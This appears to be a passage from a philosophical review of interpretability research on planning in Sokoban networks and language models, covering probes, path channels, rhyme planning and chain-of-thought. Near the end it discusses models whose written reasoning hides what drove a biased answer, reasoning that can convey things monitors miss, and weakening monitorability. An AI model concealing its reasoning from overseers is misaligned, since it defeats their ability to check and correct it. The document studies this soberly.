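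This design has no built-in program for simulating moves or searching through them. Researchers train it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase a reward, here given mainly for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this kind that solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. It solved more of the difficult levels when they made the player stand still for a few moves first, as one would expect if it were planning. Extra time might help for other reasons, though, so they looked for a plan in the activations.

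### An arrow on each square

What happens to a square in Sokoban depends mainly on the squares next to it, so Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would plan square by square. They trained linear probes to predict two things about every square:

- Box push direction: whether the player will push a box off this square later in the game and, if so, which way the next such push will go.
- Player approach direction: whether the player will step onto this square again and, if so, from which direction.

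Each probe predicts "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never" from only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square. Accuracy is measured by the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. In the second layer, the probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions of box pushes, and between 0.82 and 0.83 for the player's approach. Probes that received the contents of the board instead of the network's activations scored no more than 0.42 for any direction of box push, even when their input included the eight surrounding squares.

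The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow from tick to tick, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several can grow at once. They also change. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor that the player would need later. Within a few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that kept the corridor clear. In other levels, two routes led to the same target until one switched to a different target.

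Bush and colleagues chose these examples by hand, but they also ran a more systematic test. They built levels in which a box stood beside a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto that target would block the corridor, which had another box and target at its far end. To avoid this, the network would have to trace a route back from the far end. It solved at least half of the levels without any waiting time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three moves of waiting to do as well when the corridor was 14 squares long.

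Changing the arrows also changed the network's behaviour, so they are a plan and not just a prediction. Each probe has a vector for each of its answers, so Bush and colleagues could add the vector for "never" or "right" to the activations at a chosen square. In 200 levels where the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, they added "never" to squares on the short path and a single arrow at the start of the long one. The network then solved the level by the long path 90.1 to 98.8 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. In another 200 levels, they tried to divert a box in the same way and succeeded 56.2 to 80.6 per cent of the time. Adding vectors of similar size from untrained probes worked at most 33.7 per cent of the time. In the examples they give, the network filled in the rest of the long path itself.

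### Path channels and extension kernels

A probe combines all 32 numbers at a square. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a simpler way to read the plan. They studied another network of the same design. It solved 76.6 per cent of medium-difficulty levels, or 81.3 per cent if it first waited for six moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's channels one at a time. A channel is a sheet of numbers, one for each square of the board, and the three layers have 96 channels between them. In 20 of the channels, a high number at a square means that a box there will go in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the player, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight hold only the next move, eight mainly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning. To read the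 plan, one mostly looks up where the "box right" channel is high, where the "box down" channel is high, and so on.

The weights through which one channel affects another form small tables called kernels. The network uses them to build a plan in four ways:

1. Starting a route. Some kernels respond to the picture of the board by putting activation in path channels near boxes, targets and the player.
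2. Extending it. A forward kernel copies "right" from one square to the next square on the right, and a backward kernel copies it to the square on the left. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so that a route can go round a corner. Turn kernels have smaller weights, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.
3. Pruning it. Obstacles put negative numbers in the path channels. The extension kernels carry these numbers back along the route and cancel it.
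4. Choosing between routes. Channels for different directions reduce each other's activation at the same square, until only the strongest remains.

The extension kernels amount to partial knowledge of the game, since they encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square right.

### A plan of four pushes

The board below has a box on *a* and a target on *g*. The # signs are walls, and everything else is open floor.

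```
.  .  .  .  #
.  a  b  c  #
.  d  #  e  #
.  f  #  g  #
#  #  #  #  #
```

The solution is to push the box right off *a*, right off *b*, down off *c* and down off *e*. Pushing it down from *a* would eventually leave it stuck in the corner at *f*. In a simplified version of the mechanism, the network finds the solution as follows:

1. The box causes activation in both the "right" and "down" channels at *a*. The target causes activation in the "down" channel at *e*, because a push down from *e* would reach it.
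2. Forward kernels copy "right" from *a* to *b*, and "down" from *a* to *d*. A backward kernel copies "down" from *e* to *c*.
3. A backward turn kernel passes activation from "down" at *c* to "right" at *b*, because a push right from *b* would bring the box to *c*. The two halves of the route now meet. Meanwhile, "down" has spread from *d* to *f*, which has walls below it and to its right.
4. The walls produce negative numbers at *f*, and the kernels carry these back to *d* and then to *a*.
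5. At *a*, "right" is now stronger than "down" and suppresses it.

This leaves "right" active at *a* and *b*, and "down" active at *c* and *e*. To carry out the plan, the network copies the box's route into the channels for the player, shifted to the squares where the player has to stand. Other channels then pick out the next move. After the first push, the box appears on *b*, and kernels that detect the change erase the arrow on *a*, leaving the other three in place.

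### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues first tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next. They erased the values stored in these channels but let the network recompute them from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this difference, because erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

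They then tried to make the network take a different move by changing its activations, using 10,000 moves from ordinary games.

| What they changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next move at every square | 99.7% |
| Channels that hold the next move at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
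| Activations along a probe's direction for box moves | 82.5% |
| Activations along a probe's direction for player moves | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the weakest evidence of planning, because those channels hold only the next move. The box channels' score of 86.3 per cent is better evidence, although the test measured only one move at a time, whereas Bush and colleagues changed whole routes. The player channels scored lower because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves of both kinds. Probes did worse than the channels, apparently because they also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

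Other tests supported parts of the mechanism. When the researchers made the negative numbers at a wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. When they removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. They also started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each lacked its last two squares, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter lacked two, it chose the shorter. The network therefore seems not to compare the lengths of routes, and usually chooses short ones because they are completed first.

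The mechanism also explains why the network failed on a larger level. It learned on 10×10 boards, including the outer walls, and on a 40×40 level its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of how the network builds plans to make it build longer ones. They multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the memory by a constant, which kept the routes active for longer, and the network solved the level. (Their main text gives the constant as 1.4, but in their detailed results they report the solution at 1.2 and a network stuck in a loop at 1.4.) The network needed this change because its rule for extending routes is not fully general.

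The account is still incomplete. The extension kernels show a clean pattern when averaged, but most individual kernels don't match it. The researchers also can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. They did find similar channels and kernels in four other separately trained networks, so the main features are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

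### Maps and sentences

People usually write a Sokoban solution as a string of letters. In the notation that *SokoBench* (2026) describes, "l", "u", "r" and "d" stand for steps left, up, right and down, and capital letters stand for pushes. The four pushes in the example are R, R, D and D. The order of the letters gives the order of the moves, and a letter's position in the string doesn't correspond to a position on the board. A plan in this form would be fairly similar to a sentence.

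The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued in 2007 that maps, like sentences, have recurring parts that combine by rules. Unlike the words in a sentence, the markers on a map are arranged to match the spatial layout of the things they stand for. This makes maps efficient for spatial information but awkward for thoughts such as "every box has a target" or "the key is in the hall or the vault".

Maps also differ from descriptions in what they convey by leaving something out, as Michael Rescorla pointed out in 2009. If a map that marks churches shows none at a crossroads, it represents the crossroads as having no church, but a description that doesn't mention a church there leaves open whether there is one. He concluded that placing a marker on a map is not the same as applying a predicate to an argument.

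Bush and colleagues tested directly whether the network represents its plan as a list of moves. They trained probes to predict the network's move one to ten steps ahead, using a layer's activations for the whole board. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the probes for single squares but were only slightly better than probes that received the board itself. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network does not plan by forming a sequence of moves. The result is good evidence against a linear code for "the third move from now", but it does not rule out a non-linear code or a separate list of pushes for each box.

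A plan can be hard to find if researchers look for it in the wrong format. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI agents a trained network and Bush and colleagues' research question, but withheld the answers. The agents recovered 75.8 per cent of the findings on average, though they missed the finding that the network searches from both ends. Simpler AI research systems recovered between 6.1 and 19.2 per cent. Judging by their records, these simpler systems seem to have chosen unsuitable things to probe for early on, which held back their work on how the plan forms and what it causes.

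### The six properties, one at a time

The plan is made up of arrows, which are at least roughly discrete constituents that researchers can add or remove individually. But arrows vary in strength, and two conflicting arrows can both be partly active on the same square while the network is still planning.

For role-filler independence, we can treat squares as roles and directions as fillers. The simplified plan is then exactly a tensor product representation:

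plan = right ⊗ *a* + right ⊗ *b* + down ⊗ *c* + down ⊗ *e*

Each direction's vector has a 1 in its own channel and 0 in the others, and each square's vector has a 1 at its own position and 0 elsewhere. "Right" has the same code on every square, since one small probe can read it anywhere on the board. But the roles are squares, and there is no role for "first step" that a push could fill on any square. A network can therefore use tensor products without having anything like a sentence.

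It is doubtful that the plan has predicate-argument structure, because none of the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues could label records which box will move. If either of two boxes could reach *a*, the same arrow on *a* would apply to both. One could still read that arrow as the claim, true or false, that the box on *a* will go right. The absence of an arrow is also informative, as on Rescorla's maps, because it predicts that no box will leave that square.

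There is no good evidence of logical operators in the network's plans. A negative number rules out a push, somewhat as "not" would, but it applies only to one direction on one square. It could not rule out a combination of two pushes while allowing each separately. Competition between routes removes one alternative, whereas "or" would keep both. The network does not seem to use "if" either. When Bush and colleagues blocked a planned route with a wall mid-game, the network planned a new route, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old route.

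Inferential promiscuity is hard to assess in a network that performs only one task. The same arrows extend some routes, suppress others and direct the player, and Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably also counts them to estimate its future reward. The arrows have several uses, but each is a fixed effect of some channels on others.

The plan has some abstract content, because "box right" can apply to any box on any square. Bush and colleagues' network was trained only on levels with four boxes, but it also formed successful routes for five or six. It formed routes even after the researchers removed the player from a level. There is no sign of more general content, such as "keep the corridor clear", even though many of the network's plans do keep corridors clear.

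### Two boxes on one square

A map with one arrow per square can't show both moves if one box has to cross a square going right and another has to cross it later going down. The probes for box pushes could not have revealed the second move, because Bush and colleagues defined box push direction as the direction of the next push only.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network has separate short-term channels for about the next 10 moves and long-term channels for moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. In the example, the short-term "right" channel and the long-term "down" channel are both active at the square in advance, and "right" suppresses the short-term "down" channel. After the first box has passed, "right" switches off, and the long-term "down" channel can activate the short-term one. The long-term channels can hold a later move without interference because directions compete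 only in the short-term channels.

This could be a step towards a sentence-like format, because "now" and "later" are not places on the board, and the network appears to move "down" from one to the other as if they were roles. But long-term "down" and short-term "down" are different channels, and there is no evidence that they share a code for "down". The network may have a separate code for each pairing of direction and time.

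The solution is also more limited than a list, which could add an entry for each move. If three boxes had to cross the same square in three different directions, the long-term channels would have to hold two of the moves at once, and they have no obvious way to record which comes first. Testing the network on such levels would help show how far its representation of time extends.

### A map with movable parts

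This plan is most clearly a map because the network depends on its spatial layout. The arrows alone could be entries in a list, such as "square *a*, right", but the extension kernels work only because neighbouring squares on the board are also neighbours in the network's memory. If someone shuffled the squares in memory, all the information would still be there, but the kernels could no longer extend a route. (Taufeeque and colleagues found that many channels are displaced by a square or two, but this makes no difference because each channel shifts as a whole.) Camp considers this correspondence between the layout of the representation and the layout of the board characteristic of maps, and the network uses it to plan.

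The plan also has parts that the network can recombine. An arrow makes the same contribution wherever it occurs, and the network can combine arrows in four directions into many different routes, including routes through kinds of level absent from its training. The arrows are therefore constituents of the plan. They also have effects of their own, since changing a few of them redirects the route.

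These two descriptions are compatible, and both seem correct. They would conflict only if all recombinable parts belonged to sentences. The practical advantages of a compositional code, such as being able to read a plan the network has never formed before, do not require a language of thought.

The main limitation of this map is that a researcher can't use it to tell the order in which the network will deal with the boxes. The arrows for one box form a chain, so their order is clear, but nothing obvious connects one chain to another. This is a minor inconvenience in Sokoban, but the order could be the most important fact about a plan that included telling the owner and switching off the alarm.

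### Whether the network had any choice

A sceptic could object that the map's format comes from the network's design rather than from what it learned. The game takes place on a grid, the memory has the same shape as the grid, and a convolution applies the same weights to every square. A direction would therefore have the same code everywhere whatever the network learned, and the kernels could only pass information between neighbouring squares.

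The objection is largely right about the spatial layout, but the design did not determine that some channels would stand for pushes to the right, that obstacles would produce negative numbers, or that distant moves would have their own channels. The network can also hold information that is not tied to a particular place, because its design includes a step that summarises each channel over the whole board. It uses something like this for the next move, which it represents at every square. It could perhaps have stored a longer list of moves in the same way, but the search for such a list found little.

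We need evidence from other designs to find out whether networks use maps when their design does not favour them. Two additional experiments by Bush and colleagues help little with this, because both networks were convolutional. The first experiment found similar plans in a Sokoban network without recurrence. The second tested a network with the original design on a version of Pac-Man. Its activations gave little sign of the player's whole future route, but probes could read which squares the player would visit in the next 16 moves.

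Transformers are a better test because they have no built-in grid. OthelloGPT was never shown a board but still learned to represent one, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that editing this representation changes the model's moves. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written as text, and probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the player and the goal. Maps can therefore develop without convolutions, but these maps represent the present situation, and a network could keep such a map while planning in another format.

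The closest test of future movements, in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025), gave a discouraging result. The researchers trained recurrent networks to survive in a large world with food, water and predators. Each network's memory was a single list of 512 numbers with no spatial layout. A linear probe could use this list to predict the player's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance, but only if the network had also been trained to report its current position. Even then, the predictions might reflect habits of movement, because nobody tested whether changing the representation would change where the player went.

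## Plans in language models, unwritten and written

A language model produces its output one token at a time, and its initial training rewards it only for predicting the next token. It might still settle on a later word in advance and choose the words in between to fit. Researchers call this latent planning if the plan exists only in the model's activations and not in its written output.

### Two conditions for a latent plan

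Early studies often looked for latent planning by training probes to predict a model's later output from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, consider this too weak a test. A probe could probably predict many future tokens of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but such a model doesn't need to plan. They propose that a model engages in latent planning only if it has a representation of a later word or concept that meets two causal conditions:

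1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce the word or concept later on, and not just as the very next token.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare the way for it.

After reading "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may prevent it from naming Austin later. This would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because the next word is "is" whatever the capital is called.

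The backward condition reflects how ends determine means in ordinary planning, but it may be too strict. Someone who has decided to finish a speech with a toast has a plan for the ending, even if nothing earlier in the speech leads up to it. Forward planning alone would be enough for a plan in the broader sense of a representation that helps cause a later output.

### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses the fact that "a" and "an" come before the word that determines which of them is correct. A model that reads "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", but only because the word after that will be "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on such sentences. Every model chose "a" more than 80 per cent of the time when it was correct, but when "an" was correct, the two smallest models always got it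 wrong, the middle two did better, and only the largest chose it more than 80 per cent of the time.

The smaller models could work out the later word but failed to make the earlier word agree with it. In a similar task, the models read "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and had to choose between "is" and "are". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate the number of dogs but produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

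Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find the mechanism. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates the computation of one part of a layer, so researchers can trace how features affect each other. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the model had written "an". They activated other features that promote "an", which the model then wrote.

Switching these features off made the model less likely to choose "an" where it had previously done so correctly. Multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely where a model had been wrong, whereas doing the same to random features did not help. Increasing the planning features' activity also worked in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. When those models failed without this intervention, they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded. Neither intervention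 had much effect on sentences that required "a", which is more common than "an" and may be the models' default choice.

There are two simpler explanations. The feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. But when Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding the others fixed, the boost hurt as often as it helped, so the effect depends on the features in between. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. This is hard to rule out for that phrase, but much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where Hanna and Ameisen found the same kind of planning. The evidence for latent planning in this task is therefore good, although the plan is for a single word only two tokens away.

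### Planned rhymes

Rhyming poetry requires planning over a longer distance. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Inserting a feature for "green" made the model end the line with that word, even though it didn't rhyme.

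This meets both conditions, because suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line as well as the end. But the evidence was a few examples from one model whose weights are not public.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3 and mostly didn't find it. The largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, but it showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Near the end of the line, features that detect the approaching end led it to attend to the last word of the first line and copy the sound. When the researchers changed that sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the second line and had the model, still steered towards the new rhyme, supply it again. The model did equally well whether the rest of the line came from the steered run or the original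 one, so the steered words had not prepared for the new rhyme. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word became active a little earlier, as when one for "night" became active before "in the night".

Maar and colleagues got more positive results from 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen-3 family. They had each model complete couplets, then deleted the first line and the final word and had the model fill in that word again. Even without the first line, every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the second line must have led up to the rhyme. Steering also changed the middle of the line. One model originally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

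The two teams may disagree partly because their tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could still attend to it, which may have hidden a small contribution from the middle words. Maar and colleagues usually had to steer at the last word of the first line. Changing the activations at "wing" to resemble those at "light" might only change which word the model has read, which would naturally lead it to write a different second line.

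### Rhymes that models look up

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, dealt with this problem by comparing the last word of the first line with the line break after it. The line break has no sound of its own, so a rhyme stored there would be better evidence of a plan. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, and distinguished information that a probe can decode from information that the model uses to generate the next line.

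In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the couplet's final word clearly better than a probe at the next token did. This was specific to poetry; in ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing common words would.

Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at one token with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line ended in the new rhyme when they did this in all layers at once.

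| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme at the line break. Around its 30th layer, a few attention heads copy the rhyme from the line's last word to the line break. Replacing only what five of these heads copied produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent when all the activations at the line break were replaced in the best single layer. In the other 13 models, including smaller versions of Gemma, replacing the activations at the line break had almost no effect.

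Those 13 models apparently look back at the rhyming word when they need it instead of storing it beforehand. A probe at the line break could still have made it seem that some of them had a plan there. The experiment used only five pairs of poems and tested positions near the line break, so it doesn't rule out that a model chooses a particular word later in the line.

### Routes through a grid

A plan for a sequence of actions could have more structure than a plan for a word. Arghal and colleagues looked for the first kind in GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through text grids towards a goal square. The model received the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning and then chose one move at a time.

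A non-linear probe decoded the coarse map in the model's activations much better than a linear probe did, identifying the contents of about 75 per cent of squares in 11×11 grids, compared with 39 per cent. Even in 15×15 grids, the non-linear probe's best estimates of the player's and goal's positions were less than two squares off on average, but it often missed walls.

The model's moves were optimal on the decoded maps 82.5 per cent of the time. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9 per cent would have been right on the decoded map. The model may therefore have been moving sensibly towards the goal, but based on an inaccurate representation of the grid. It's hard to know how much weight to give the 57.9 per cent figure, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a wrong move can easily look right on an inaccurate map.

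Arghal and colleagues also trained a probe to output the model's next ten moves all at once, so that its later guesses could not build on its earlier ones. They counted a prediction of the first *N* moves as correct only if every move was right. Random guessing would succeed with probability

0.25^*N*

which is 25 per cent for one move and about 0.1 per cent for five. From activations recorded after the written reasoning, the best probe got the first move right 66.49 per cent of the time. From activations recorded before the reasoning, it managed only 41.5 per cent. For the first five moves, however, the best result was 7.3 per cent, and it came from before the reasoning. The decoded map also became less accurate, falling from about 75 to 60 per cent. Writing seems to make the next move clearer in the activations at the expense of the rest of the route.

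The result for five moves is far above random guessing, but this is an easy standard to beat because routes often continue in a straight line. Suppose that the probe could decode only the first move, with 41.5 per cent accuracy, and always predicted that the model would repeat it. If the model repeated its previous move 65 per cent of the time, the probe would get all five moves right in

0.415 × 0.65⁴ ≈ 0.074

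or 7.4 per cent of cases. A fairer baseline would take such habits into account. Nor is there good evidence that the model uses what the probe decodes. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid where the player or goal had moved, the model's choice changed only if they did so in all layers at once, at the tokens of the grid or just before the answer. By the causal definition, they have found information about future moves but haven't shown that it is a plan.

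The model's behaviour also suggests that something besides the instructions affected its routes. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of those runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in identical grids without a key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Being able to read the key or the goal square from the model's activations is not enough to establish that either was in any sense one of its goals.

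### Order, subgoals and conditions

These plans do have some reusable parts. The feature for "accountant" that helps Qwen-3 choose "an" appears to represent the word whether or not the model is planning to say it, so the plan shares a constituent with representations of text the model has read. Representations of rhymes can also be small compounds. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 represents the sound "-ayed" with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant, both of which can recur in other rhymes.

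Constituents can also lack information that a plan needs. In Spanish, the choice between "el" and "la" depends on the gender of the next noun. When the answer to a question was "el pulpo" (the octopus), Qwen-3's planning features responded to the English word "octopus". English nouns have no grammatical gender, which may help explain why the experiments in Spanish were less successful.

Evidence of order is much weaker. The probe for routes predicts the first move, the second move and so on, but nobody tested whether "left" has the same code as a first move and as a third, or unrelated codes. One could check this as McCoy and colleagues did for lists, by training the probe only on routes that never have "left" in third place and then testing it on routes that do.

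Subgoals raise a similar problem. In one of the grids that Arghal and colleagues used, the model had to fetch a key to unlock a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. This doesn't show that its activations represented a nested plan, in which fetching the key is part of opening the door and opening the door is part of reaching the goal. The model reasoned in writing before every move, so it could have dealt with one stage at a time without representing the later ones.

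Better evidence of subgoals comes from networks that are not language models. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes networks trained only to predict an agent's next action in a grid. Linear probes could decode the agent's current subgoal from the networks' activations, and the researchers steered the agent towards subgoals by changing those activations. The networks had therefore learned something more abstract than single moves. However, a code for the current subgoal does not represent a sequence of subgoals.

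Conditional plans are even harder to find, and none of these experiments looked for one. A simple test would be to tell a model "if the key is red, go left, and otherwise go right" before revealing the colour. If the model's activations contained a conditional plan, researchers should be able to find both branches in advance and change one without affecting the other.

There is also little sign of a general planning system that could combine all these elements. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that the heads that carry rhymes contribute little to answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after simpler ways of reducing their errors run out. In ordinary training, a model always receives the correct previous words, so it never has to continue from a mistake such as writing "a" before "accountant".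 They think reinforcement learning, in which a model does continue from its own mistakes, might create more pressure to plan. Latent planning also increased with model size in their experiments, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well plan further ahead than these small ones.

### Written reasoning as a medium of thought

A written plan can easily have the structure that the evidence on latent plans has not shown. For example, "First fetch the key. If the door is still locked, look for another key" contains ordered steps and a condition, and more steps could be added indefinitely. Language models now routinely write such text, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. If a model thinks by writing this text, its language of thought might be English.

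The name "chain of thought" doesn't establish that the network is thinking. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) criticises the use of words like "thinking" for what is an instruction to write intermediate text. It notes that the title of the paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting said the method elicits reasoning, but the paper explicitly left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'".

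The philosopher Daniel Rothschild makes a more substantial argument in *Language and Thought* (2024), concluding that natural language can itself be a medium of thought. He observed that the only AI systems that reasoned well across many subjects were those trained on large amounts of language. He thinks this is because language makes inference manageable by leaving out irrelevant detail. A 15-second video of someone stealing a bicycle takes about 12 million bits to store, while the sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes only a couple of hundred. There are also far fewer possible next words than possible next frames of a video. In 2026 he added that models that reason in writing support his view.

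Rothschild thinks this undermines Fodor, who had dismissed the idea that a system could learn to reason in a natural language without already having a language of thought. An untrained network has random weights, so it presumably has no such language. This is a good objection to Fodor's account of learning, but it doesn't show that a trained network has no inner language. Training might produce one, and the codes for roles and fillers that McCoy and colleagues found in language models are at least a candidate. A model could then translate English into an inner code and back, as Fodor thought people do.

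Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, gives language a more limited role. He thinks a language model is more like a mind's inner speech than a complete mind. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that children who talk to themselves are learning to direct their own thinking, and that this speech gradually becomes silent. A child learning to tie their shoes may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to remember the steps. Jean Piaget, by contrast, regarded such talk as an immature form of conversation that children grow out of. Buckner sides with Vygotsky and connects the idea to Smolensky's 1988 proposal that a slow, step-by-step rule interpreter could run on top of a network that is better at matching patterns.

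In Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google, a language model was told to move blocks into bowls of a different colour. It wrote three subgoals, beginning with "yellow block in blue bowl". It then wrote an instruction for the next step, and other parts of the system reported in English whether the step had succeeded. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift, the model wrote a new subgoal of finding a lighter one. These sentences functioned as part of the plan because the rest of the system used them.

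Another system that Buckner describes, Tree of Thoughts, writes several possible next steps, evaluates them and abandons the unpromising ones. In a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24, it raised GPT-4's success rate from 7.3 to 74 per cent. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the comparison still shows how much a system can gain from writing down partial solutions and returning to them.

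### Whether the writing determines the answer

The robot's separate parts had no other way to share a plan. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also use its activations, so researchers have to test whether the text matters. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B in a grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately.

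The average probability of the model's eventual move rose from 0.35 near the beginning of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the model explicitly committed to a move in the text, and in nearly all of them its preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. This could mean that the rest of the text merely reports a decision the model has already made.

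That conclusion would be premature, because half of the reasoning had already been written, and it could have determined the move by describing where the key was, without naming the move. The text could also still change the model's preference. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the preferred move always changed if the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, and changed 62.5 per cent of the time even if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed it in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

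Another test combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from a different one. The reasoning that the model had apparently written affected its choice more than the grid in the prompt did. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in the situation the prompt described.

Changing the activations directly was much less effective than transplanting text. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6 per cent of the time, no better than adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning worked in 20.8 per cent of cases at best. This comparison favours the text, because a transplanted text replaces all the earlier reasoning, whereas the researchers left the activations at earlier tokens unchanged and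 the model could still use them.

These experiments show that written reasoning strongly influences what the model does, but not that the reasoning's sentence structure matters. A sentence recommending "left" might work only because it contains the word "left". A stricter test would reverse two steps of a written plan, or change "if" to "unless", and check whether the model's actions changed accordingly. In three examples, the model also chose to move into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the wall blocked its way.

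A more serious objection is that written reasoning can conceal what determines the answer. Maar and colleagues discuss studies from 2023 and 2025 in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer. The models often wrote explanations that justified the answer without revealing where it came from. Maar and colleagues regard this as a form of latent planning, because the model must represent the suggested answer before it writes an explanation that leads up to it. On this account, the chain of thought is a well-formed argument in English that leaves out the plan behind it, and it plays the same part as the middle of a line of poetry that ends in "rabbit".

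In an ordinary transformer, the weights, the prompt and the words written so far determine every activation. A model therefore can't pass hidden information from one token to the next independently of the text, but it can work out the same unstated answer from the prompt at each token, or choose words that convey something a human reader would miss. This remains a practical concern, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems, partly by reading their reasoning, are weakening.

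Some experimental models reason without writing out their steps. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes continuous thought models, which feed an activation vector from one step directly into the next, without choosing a word in between. These vectors have no inherent translation into words. If these models can reason as well as those that write, intermediate reasoning doesn't have to be in a public language, and anyone who wants to read it will first have to work out the format of the vectors.

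## Combining goals with "and", "or" and "not"

A system has compositional goals if it can combine goals it already has into new ones and pursue them without further training. If a robot with compositional goals had learned to fetch a key and to reach a door, it could also pursue "the key or the door", "the door, but not through the vault" and "the key, then the door". There is little evidence that language models have inner symbols for "not" and "or" that apply to facts, but operations on goals might be easier to build or learn, because they only have to produce the right behaviour.

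### Goals as programs

People invent new goals all the time. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, mention a man who set out to park in every space of a grocery store's car park. To study such goals, they showed people a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a game for one player. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a program that takes a record of someone's play and returns a score.

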